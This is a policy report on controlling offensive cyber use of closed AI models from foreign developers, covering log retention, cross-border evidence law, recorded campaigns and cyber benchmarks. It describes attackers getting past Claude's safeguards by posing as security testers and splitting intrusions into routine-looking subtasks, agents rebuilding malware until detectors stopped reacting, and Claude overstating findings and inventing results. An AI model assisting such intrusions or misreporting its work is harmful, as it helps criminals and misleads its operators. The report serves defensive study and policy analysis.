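# Controlling the Offensive Cyber Use of Closed AI Models from Foreign Developers

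## What a closed model is, and what changes when its developer is abroad

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, stay with its developer. Customers use it over the internet, sending text and receiving text in reply. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's models are closed.

A customer of such a service can be almost anywhere, and some customers break into computer systems. An offensive cyber operation is unauthorised entry into computer systems to spy, steal, disrupt or extort, including the preparation for it. When someone runs one with help from a model in another country, the attacker, the model and the victim may be under three different governments. Companies and states share the job of controlling that use, with companies deciding who gets an account and what the model will do for them. In this report, "foreign" depends on the country in question,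 so an American model is foreign in France and China, and a Chinese model is foreign in the United States.

### Closed and open weights

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model behaves usefully. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download, run and alter its weights. It avoids the more familiar term "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum that runs from models a company uses only internally, through hosted services, to full release of weights, data and code. The distinction that matters for control is whether the weights have left the developer's possession.

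A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

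Many safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model, such as a classifier (a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks misuse). Users can't switch off a classifier on the provider's servers, but someone with a downloaded copy of the model can run it without one. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but further training can remove those refusals. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B in 2023 for less than $200, according to NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government analysis from 2024. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

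Closed models are still not safe, because users can get around their safeguards, as they can with open-weight models. But the provider of a closed model can notice this, fix the weakness and cut off the user, which the publisher of an open-weight model generally can't do. This advantage is temporary for any given level of ability, because open-weight models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. An attacker refused by every closed provider can therefore wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, or use a slightly less capable one that is already available.

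### The path of a request

The simplest way to use a closed model is directly through the developer's own service. The user opens an account, usually with an email address and a means of payment, and either types into a chat window or gets an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the model and identifies the account to bill. The developer can see the account details, the network address each request comes from, and the full text of the request and the answer. It can refuse to answer a single request, suspend the key, close the account or withdraw the model from everyone.

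The provider can often see more than a conversation. A model on its own only produces text, so an attacker connects it to software, often on the attacker's own machine, that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results as the next message. The commands, the error messages and sometimes the stolen data therefore pass through the provider's servers. The provider does not see what the attacker does by hand between requests or with other tools.

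A provider sees less about who is using its model when another company sits between it and the user. A firm that builds a product on a model may send all its customers' requests through one API key, so the provider knows the firm but not necessarily the person typing. Proxy networks exploit this by reselling access through accounts that hide the real customers. A stolen key is worse in a way, because the account behind it belongs to a real and respectable customer.

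Cloud companies add a further layer, and it matters a lot which company is involved. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Claude through its Bedrock service. It receives the model from Anthropic and runs it in accounts that Anthropic cannot access. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, checks it with automated classifiers and may have its own staff review what they flag. It does not share the stored traffic with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, there is no stored traffic to review, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

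This arrangement is recent. In June 2026, AWS customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to share their prompts with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that this defeated Bedrock's purpose as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). AWS has since taken over the review.

The roles are nearly reversed on Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while Microsoft handles logins, access rules and billing. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that automatic safeguards there can pass flagged content to Anthropic's safety team. Which company holds the evidence of a model's use can therefore depend on where the customer bought access. If an attacker splits a job between a direct Anthropic account and a Bedrock account, Anthropic and Amazon each have only part of the record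 in their logs.

How long a company keeps logs matters as much as which company keeps them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of at least 30 days on every platform for the company's most capable models. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. OpenAI removes API customers' requests and answers from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, and it offers some business customers a service with no retention.

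Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers disliked Anthropic's 30-day rule, and the company loosened it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a scheme in which the logs can sit in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic, but the warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review the traffic. While the scheme rolls out, eligible customers can use some of these models with no retention, although live classifiers and account enforcement still apply. In August, OpenAI announced its own way of monitoring without keeping prompts, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. This is probably a sensible trade-off for a bank, but if someone steals the bank's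 access key and uses the model, the best record of the misuse may belong to the bank, so an investigator would have to ask the bank as well as the developer.

### Where a model can help an attacker

Security professionals divide a cyber operation into stages. The most widely used list, MITRE ATT&CK, has fourteen, and *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) gives an example of AI assistance for each. The fourteen stages can be grouped into five without much loss.

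| Stage | What the attacker does | Where a model can help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Gathers information about possible victims and prepares tools and servers | Scanning for weak entry points; finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them |
| Getting in | Enters the network and runs malicious code | Writing emails that trick a particular employee; choosing the exploit that fits a known flaw |
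| Spreading | Steals passwords, gains higher permissions, explores the network and moves between machines | Spotting passwords that someone stored unprotected; working out which machines are worth reaching |
| Taking data or doing damage | Copies out what is valuable, or disrupts and destroys | Picking out sensitive material; identifying the disruption that would hurt most |
| Staying hidden | Keeps a way back in, avoids detection and sends instructions to captured machines | Making the intruder's traffic resemble the network's normal traffic |

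The last row isn't really last, since an intruder has to stay hidden from the moment of entry.

Speeding up one stage of a cyber operation doesn't speed up the whole operation by the same amount. Withers describes cyber operations as "tactically fast but operationally slow" because a single step can take seconds, but a sophisticated campaign usually takes months of human planning and coordination. A model that only writes better phishing emails leaves most of that work to humans, while one that can run several stages in sequence and adjust when something fails takes over far more of it. In September 2025, Withers still saw mainly the first kind of help, with early signs of the second. A year later, Anthropic reported attempted misuse that included sophisticated attacks, in which AI agents could take destructive actions by themselves.

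Much of the table also describes ordinary defensive work. Companies pay people to scan their networks, find flaws and try to break in, so that they can fix the weaknesses. When a user asks for help testing a server for weaknesses, the provider often can't tell from the text alone whether the user owns the server.

### Three countries

Suppose an attacker in country A uses a model from a provider in country B to break into a company in country C. The company's investigators see an intrusion from a server that the attacker rented. Their records may not show that a model was involved. The provider has the attacker's requests to the model, which may include the victim's name, but it may not have noticed them among millions of others.

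The provider can cut the attacker off, and so can a cloud company if the request came through one. AWS, for example, reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions. The government of C cannot cut the attacker off. It can ask A to arrest the attacker, but A is unlikely to do so if the attacker works for A.

To get the logs, C mostly has to go through the law of B. OpenAI (2026) serves most users through an American company and users who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland through an Irish one. The user's place of residence, not the victim's location, determines which company holds the contract and so which law governs a request. A French prosecutor with a French victim and a suspect who lives in Brazil therefore has to deal with the American company.

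That company may answer a foreign government directly in some cases where US law allows it, but it probably has little room to share what the user actually wrote. ZwillGen's *Responding to Foreign Requests for Data Through the MLAT Process*, a law firm's 2017 guide updated in April 2026, gives the usual reading that US law generally bars American communications companies from handing stored user content directly to foreign governments. The standard alternative is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury. An attack on a hospital might meet that test, but the theft of trade secrets would not. Anthropic has a similar exception, and it generally asks authorities seeking data on API and enterprise customers to approach the customer first.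 That's reasonable when the customer is a bank whose API key was stolen, but much less so when the customer is the suspect.

Mutual legal assistance takes 10 months on average, according to the European Commission's *E-evidence* page, but logs may last only 30 days. If an investigator asks for preservation, OpenAI's American company will hold the data for 90 days and extend that by another 90. That total of 180 days is still well short of 10 months, and the request only helps if the investigator already knows which account to name and the request arrives before the logs expire.

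Investigators had the same trouble with online services before AI models. In Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), which covers requests made in 2024, judicial authorities inside and outside the EU complained that formal channels were too slow and that they had lost evidence because data was kept only briefly or not at all. In the report's sample, 76% of EU requests for voluntary cooperation succeeded. But 82% of those requests went to Google and Meta, which have had years to build teams to handle them, so the figure is weak evidence about AI companies.

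Since 18 August 2026, the EU has had a faster procedure, which lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. The order applies to providers that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data, and companies that don't comply risk penalties of up to 2% of worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). It is not obvious whether a company that serves an AI model counts as a covered provider. The order also can't recover logs that the provider has already deleted.

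### Three different worries

Governments that worry about foreign closed models may have quite different things in mind.

One worry is that hostile actors can rent abilities they could not build. Developing a leading model takes enormous spending on research and computing. A criminal group or a small intelligence service has neither the money nor the chips to do this, but it can afford an account. This worry applies to domestic models too, and the provider's own government shares it because its citizens are among the possible victims.

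Another is the lack of authority that the three-country case exposes. The government of C may have excellent laws on computer crime and AI, and still depend on a company in B to notice the attack, stop it and tell someone. Spy agencies can be worse placed than the police. Canada's intelligence service cannot use legal assistance treaties at all, according to *Lawful Access Challenges*, a report by NSICOP, the Canadian parliamentary committee that oversees such agencies. This lack of authority comes entirely from the developer's location. If the same company were in C, a court there could order it to hand over the logs.

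A country whose companies and security teams depend on a foreign model can also lose access to it if the provider withdraws it, whether by choice or on its government's orders. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, according to PixelMind AI. Downloaded weights don't carry this risk because nobody can take them back, which is also why they can't be controlled.

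Addressing the other two worries can make dependence a bigger problem, because every power that lets a provider or its government shut out an attacker in A could also shut out a hospital in C. The more freely B uses such powers, the more reason C has to prefer a model that B can't switch off.

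## Recorded attacks that used closed models from another country

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which Chinese attackers used an American model against victims in several countries. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have published cases of cyber misuse since then. Anthropic's accounts are by far the most detailed, so the public record covers Claude much better than any other model.

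### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002 (GTG, short for Generative Threat Group, is its label for attackers it finds misusing AI). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

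The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands as well as write text. They built software around it that broke an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it.

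A person chose each target. Claude then explored the target's systems, found a weak point, wrote code to exploit it and summarised the results. A person then decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested what they opened and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved using stolen passwords to go deeper into the systems and made the final decision about which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

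Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It bases this on the pattern and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. That pace is strong evidence that nobody typed the commands one by one, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate leaves out any time the operators spent picking targets or working with other tools, and the true human share was probably larger.

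Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most of the group's tools were free programs that professional testers also use. The custom part was the software that connected them to Claude, and other attackers copied that idea within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that free software now reproduces much of it.

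### A Russian group that rebuilt its malware automatically

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its main cases is GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage because of the group's methods, its targets and the language one operator spoke. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that the activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

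Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

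The group, GTG-20006, used Claude at every stage, from listing targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, it had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then modify and rebuild each detected program until the product no longer reacted. Security products recognise many malicious programs by features that analysts have seen before, and changing a program to avoid recognition used to take skilled people time. The human operators mainly refined the instructions behind these workflows and decided whom to target.

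Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. The qualification matters because the company gives no figures for how quickly the agents rebuilt a program or how often the new version worked against a real victim.

This case has better outside support than the others. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published an investigation of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks and linked them to a group it calls Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, as Martin notes. Microsoft's work supports the attribution and the account of those attacks, but Anthropic is the only source for what Claude did in the wider operation.

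### A continuous search for unknown flaws

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. Anthropic calls their work espionage and notes that some of what they collected matches the interests of state intelligence, but it does not identify a government body that directed them.

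The group had Claude search for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about, and the search continued while the operators were away. AI agents took apart the software of security products and network devices and suggested where flaws might be. They wrote code to exploit a suspected flaw, tested the code on a copy of the product in a lab and revised it until it worked. The operators also told some agents to back up their findings with evidence, probably to guard against the kind of invented results that had troubled GTG-1002.

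In a month, one workflow aimed at network devices produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic called "possible" zero-days, some of which may not have been real flaws. A separate effort against a major security product that companies install to detect intruders found several flaws that the group confirmed in its own lab.

The group targeted about fifty organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and government. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, reached the live systems of a retailer, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including pages from US military websites.

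People built the workflows, read their output and took part in the intrusions that followed. Anthropic adds that they did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although the automated workflows reached far beyond it. In those hands-on cases, the attackers and victims were in the same country and only the model was abroad, but Chinese investigators would still have needed logs from an American company.

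### Data theft in hours

The September report also describes several clusters of criminals, together labelled GTG-50014, that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters. This collective steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The attackers then used the working keys to get into companies' systems.

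Claude was most useful after that point, in systems the attackers had never seen. An operator set a general goal, such as using a stolen password or finding customer data, and Claude examined the system, wrote and ran the necessary scripts, reported back and repeated this until it was done. The operator often didn't understand the victim's system at all. In one case, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token, a digital pass that lets software act in a developer's name, and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

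The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Through another software company, they reached the data of roughly 200 of its customers. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They said they could control home charging of electric cars through an energy company, which Anthropic reports only as a claim. Humans still ran the extortion and sold the data. The attackers did part of the work with AI access stolen from victims, as did two other groups in Anthropic's report, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029.

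Three hours is fast, but Anthropic doesn't compare it with the time a skilled crew would have needed without Claude. It also notes that the attacks in the report relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Autonomy seems to affect mainly how many victims a small group can attack at once, and it is a poor guide to how much harm each victim suffers.

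### A larger sample of misuse

Case studies cover the attackers whom Anthropic found most remarkable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK list. This produced 13,873 observations, including some from every stage on the list.

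| What people used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of the banned users wanted help preparing tools and making them harder to detect. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network, which GTG-1002 did routinely. The typical banned user was therefore much more like a programmer with a malicious project than someone running autonomous spying operations.

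The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. They added these three parts instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

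Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Some evidence suggests that users' behaviour changed. They asked more often for help with tasks that imply they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts or automating data theft, and less often for help with malware and phishing. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at recognising live intrusions during the year, more of them would appear among the banned accounts even if attackers behaved as before.

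The researchers included only the accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to match against the list. Someone who asked for one suspicious script and left was probably excluded, so the sample is likely to look more serious than misuse in general. The published results also leave out the users' countries, so readers can't tell how much of this misuse crossed a border.

Large cases are hard to spot partly because a count of techniques does not show how they are linked. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It was dangerous because its software linked those techniques into a single operation.

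### Cases from Amazon, Google and OpenAI

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in the product because these firewalls had weak passwords and management pages open to the internet.

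The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, and once gave one of them the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach further machines. With this help, the attacker copied the full password databases of several organisations and went after backup servers, a common step before a ransom attack. But the attacker mostly failed at jobs that required more than the simplest automated approach. If a victim had installed its updates or closed the relevant entry points, the attacker couldn't adapt the AI's plan and moved on to an easier target.

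Amazon knew all this because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could access. Amazon could therefore see how the attacker used both AI services, along with the attacker's notes on what went wrong, a combination that neither AI provider is likely to have seen.

Google also has more than one source of information about attacks, because it provides the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how APT27, a group Google links to China, used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network of relay devices, which probably serves to hide where intrusions come from. Another case is PROMPTSPY, spyware for Android phones that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives the place to tap or swipe. But Google found that attackers mostly use AI models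 as other people do, for research and solving technical problems.

In another case from the same report, the model is unknown. Several criminal groups planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, and it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. It had no logs and judged from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered it. This may well be a case of cross-border misuse of a closed model, but the criminals could just as easily have run an open-weight model on their own computer.

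Later reports from Google describe faster and more automated attacks. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, attackers who had taken over a cloud resource used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass password-stealing campaign in less than six hours. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on resisting machine-speed intrusions, in which attackers use AI agent frameworks originally meant for security testing. By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a growing move from simple prompting to frameworks with several agents.

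Many of these frameworks work with models from different companies. Google described a suspected Chinese group that had used two of the frameworks against a Japanese technology firm, but it didn't name the underlying model. So a victim can have good evidence of an AI-driven attack and still not know which provider to ask for logs.

OpenAI has published less about intrusions. Its June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns. In August the company banned Russian accounts over another influence operation, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026).

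In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and for writing scripts. The users wrote in Chinese, their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and their activity overlapped with that of groups other security firms already tracked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) judged that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and gained no new offensive abilities from its models. That judgment was reasonable given the cases OpenAI had, but it came a month before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, and models have improved a great deal since.

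### Attackers who use Chinese services

The closed models named in these cases are all American. There is very little evidence that attackers have used closed Chinese models, and the few leads mostly involve open-weight models.

Amazon didn't name the AI services used in the firewall campaign. An anonymous online summary, also titled *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, lists DeepSeek and Claude among them, but an anonymous summary is weak evidence. Even if the summary is right, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so cutting the attacker off from DeepSeek's own service would not have denied the attacker the model.

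Another lead is malware that calls an AI model while it runs. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* summarises Google's November 2025 findings on malware families linked to Russian and North Korean groups. The malware used models such as Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI also reports that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. These operations are propaganda and harassment campaigns, so this is only indirect evidence about intrusions.

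It can also be unclear which model a Chinese service uses. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their own, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. An attacker who paid for a Chinese model could therefore have received help from an American one.

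The published cases don't show that attackers avoid closed Chinese models, because nearly all of them come from American companies, which can't see a Chinese provider's traffic. The public record might look much the same if attackers were using closed Chinese services every day. Attackers may still prefer American models because those models are more capable, or download Chinese weights because nobody can then watch what they do.

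### How far to trust the reports

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable it has found. Martin notes that the company gives no broader figures for the scale of the misuse it detects. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how many campaigns like GTG-20006 it finds in a year, let alone how many it misses.

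Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards. This is encouraging, but fewer people had access to those models for as long, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

A provider also sees only its own part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages of an attack. The logs are also limited as evidence of success because they record what the model told the attacker, which can be wrong, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed. A claimed theft therefore needs confirmation from the victim or another source. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions in that campaign, but it named no victims and published no technical indicators that other companies could use to check their own networks. Its September 2026 report does include such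 indicators.

Attribution is also uncertain. In its 2025 report, Anthropic called GTG-1002 state-sponsored without giving the evidence. Investigators have traditionally treated sophistication as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic now says this sign is no longer reliable, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a team. If that is right, it weakens some attributions to governments, possibly including Anthropic's own. Language and choice of targets remain useful clues, though a careful attacker can fake both.

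Secondhand accounts of the cases also lose some precision. CyberScoop wrote that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop also described the Chinese zero-day search as the work of two undergraduates, although Anthropic had identified two undergraduates within a larger group.

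Commercial interests can encourage or discourage companies from reporting misuse. A frightening report helps sell protection, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's November findings alongside its Gemini-based security product. But a provider that discloses misuse also reveals that its model helped spies and thieves, while a competitor that never investigates can stay silent. Martin reported that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, made this point about the coverage of Anthropic's report. Agranovich said that the public knew about the attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them, and that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

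## Judging how much can be gained by controlling one model

Cutting an attacker off from a model achieves little if the attacker can do the same work with another one. The gain from a restriction therefore depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best substitute, and on how long it stays better. Uplift, meaning what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, looks much larger when the comparison is with an attacker who has no AI, but by late 2026 few attackers have to work without it.

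### How testers measure hacking ability

Many tests are modeled on capture-the-flag competitions, in which hackers break into a deliberately flawed program or server to find hidden text called the flag. Scoring is easy because a model either finds the flag or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a suite of 96 short tasks, each testing a narrow skill such as attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest need about ten years of experience, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

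Solving puzzles one at a time doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack, so testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the model has to work through a long chain of steps without human help. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes, so they can tell a model that stalls early from one that nearly finishes.

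Other tests use real software. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working exploit, and the benchmark records how far it gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. The security company Irregular goes further with FrontierCyber, a suite in which models do open-ended research on real targets.

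### What the leading closed models can do

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The two scored similarly on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, at 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, according to gentic.news. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the best did so in six or seven of ten attempts, according to a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). If only one of the four were restricted, an attacker who lost access to it could try the other three.

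AISI later built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for a model to find. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

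*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test. Half of the runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The article also quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the test to go unbeaten for a lot longer.

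Results on real software have moved just as quickly. In the July assessment, the leading American models reached the top level of ExploitBench, full control over what code runs, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. By September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Public write-ups exist for many of the older flaws, so the model's training data may have included some of them. The 39% is probably the better guide to what an attacker could do with a newly found flaw.

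Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of real targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High", and AISI said that the Zero Energy results support this. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both criteria involve hardened targets, so the rating is compatible with Irregular's finding only if OpenAI uses "hardened" more loosely than Irregular uses "fully hardened".

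AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with 8 months in its estimate three months earlier. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. A judgement about what one model adds can therefore be out of date within a few months.

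### What the tests leave out

AISI and CAISI switch off the closed models' safeguards for these tests to measure the most that a model can do. The public version has those safeguards, so the scores show what an attacker would gain by getting past them completely.

Simulated networks are also easier than many real ones. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has a security team watching, and in The Last Ones a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The Last Ones also gives the model initial access to the network, so it doesn't test whether the model could break in. In the Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

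A company with an alert security team may be a good deal safer from these models than the range results suggest, because Zero Energy had no defenders to evade. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, but their evasion scores in Irregular's short challenges were nearly the same, at 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. On simulated network attacks in those challenges, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%.

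Other omissions make models look weaker than they would be if an attacker were using them. The tested models work alone, whereas the operators of GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of September 2025, checked Claude's findings and decided what to do next. Testers also limit how many tokens a model can use in each run. Tokens are pieces of text, somewhat shorter than a word, that AI companies charge for. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens each, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An attacker who expects to steal something valuable can afford more tokens than a test allows.

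For these reasons, a single score is a poor measure of danger. Judging a restriction depends on comparing models, and those comparisons are more reliable because every model that attempts a range without defenders has the same advantage.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for an attacker shut out of the closed ones. In a July 2026 study, AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. It gave both the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar result, and counted the months between their release dates. AISI used 70 of the 96 short tasks, to allow comparison with older results, and gave each model five attempts per task. On The Last Ones, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

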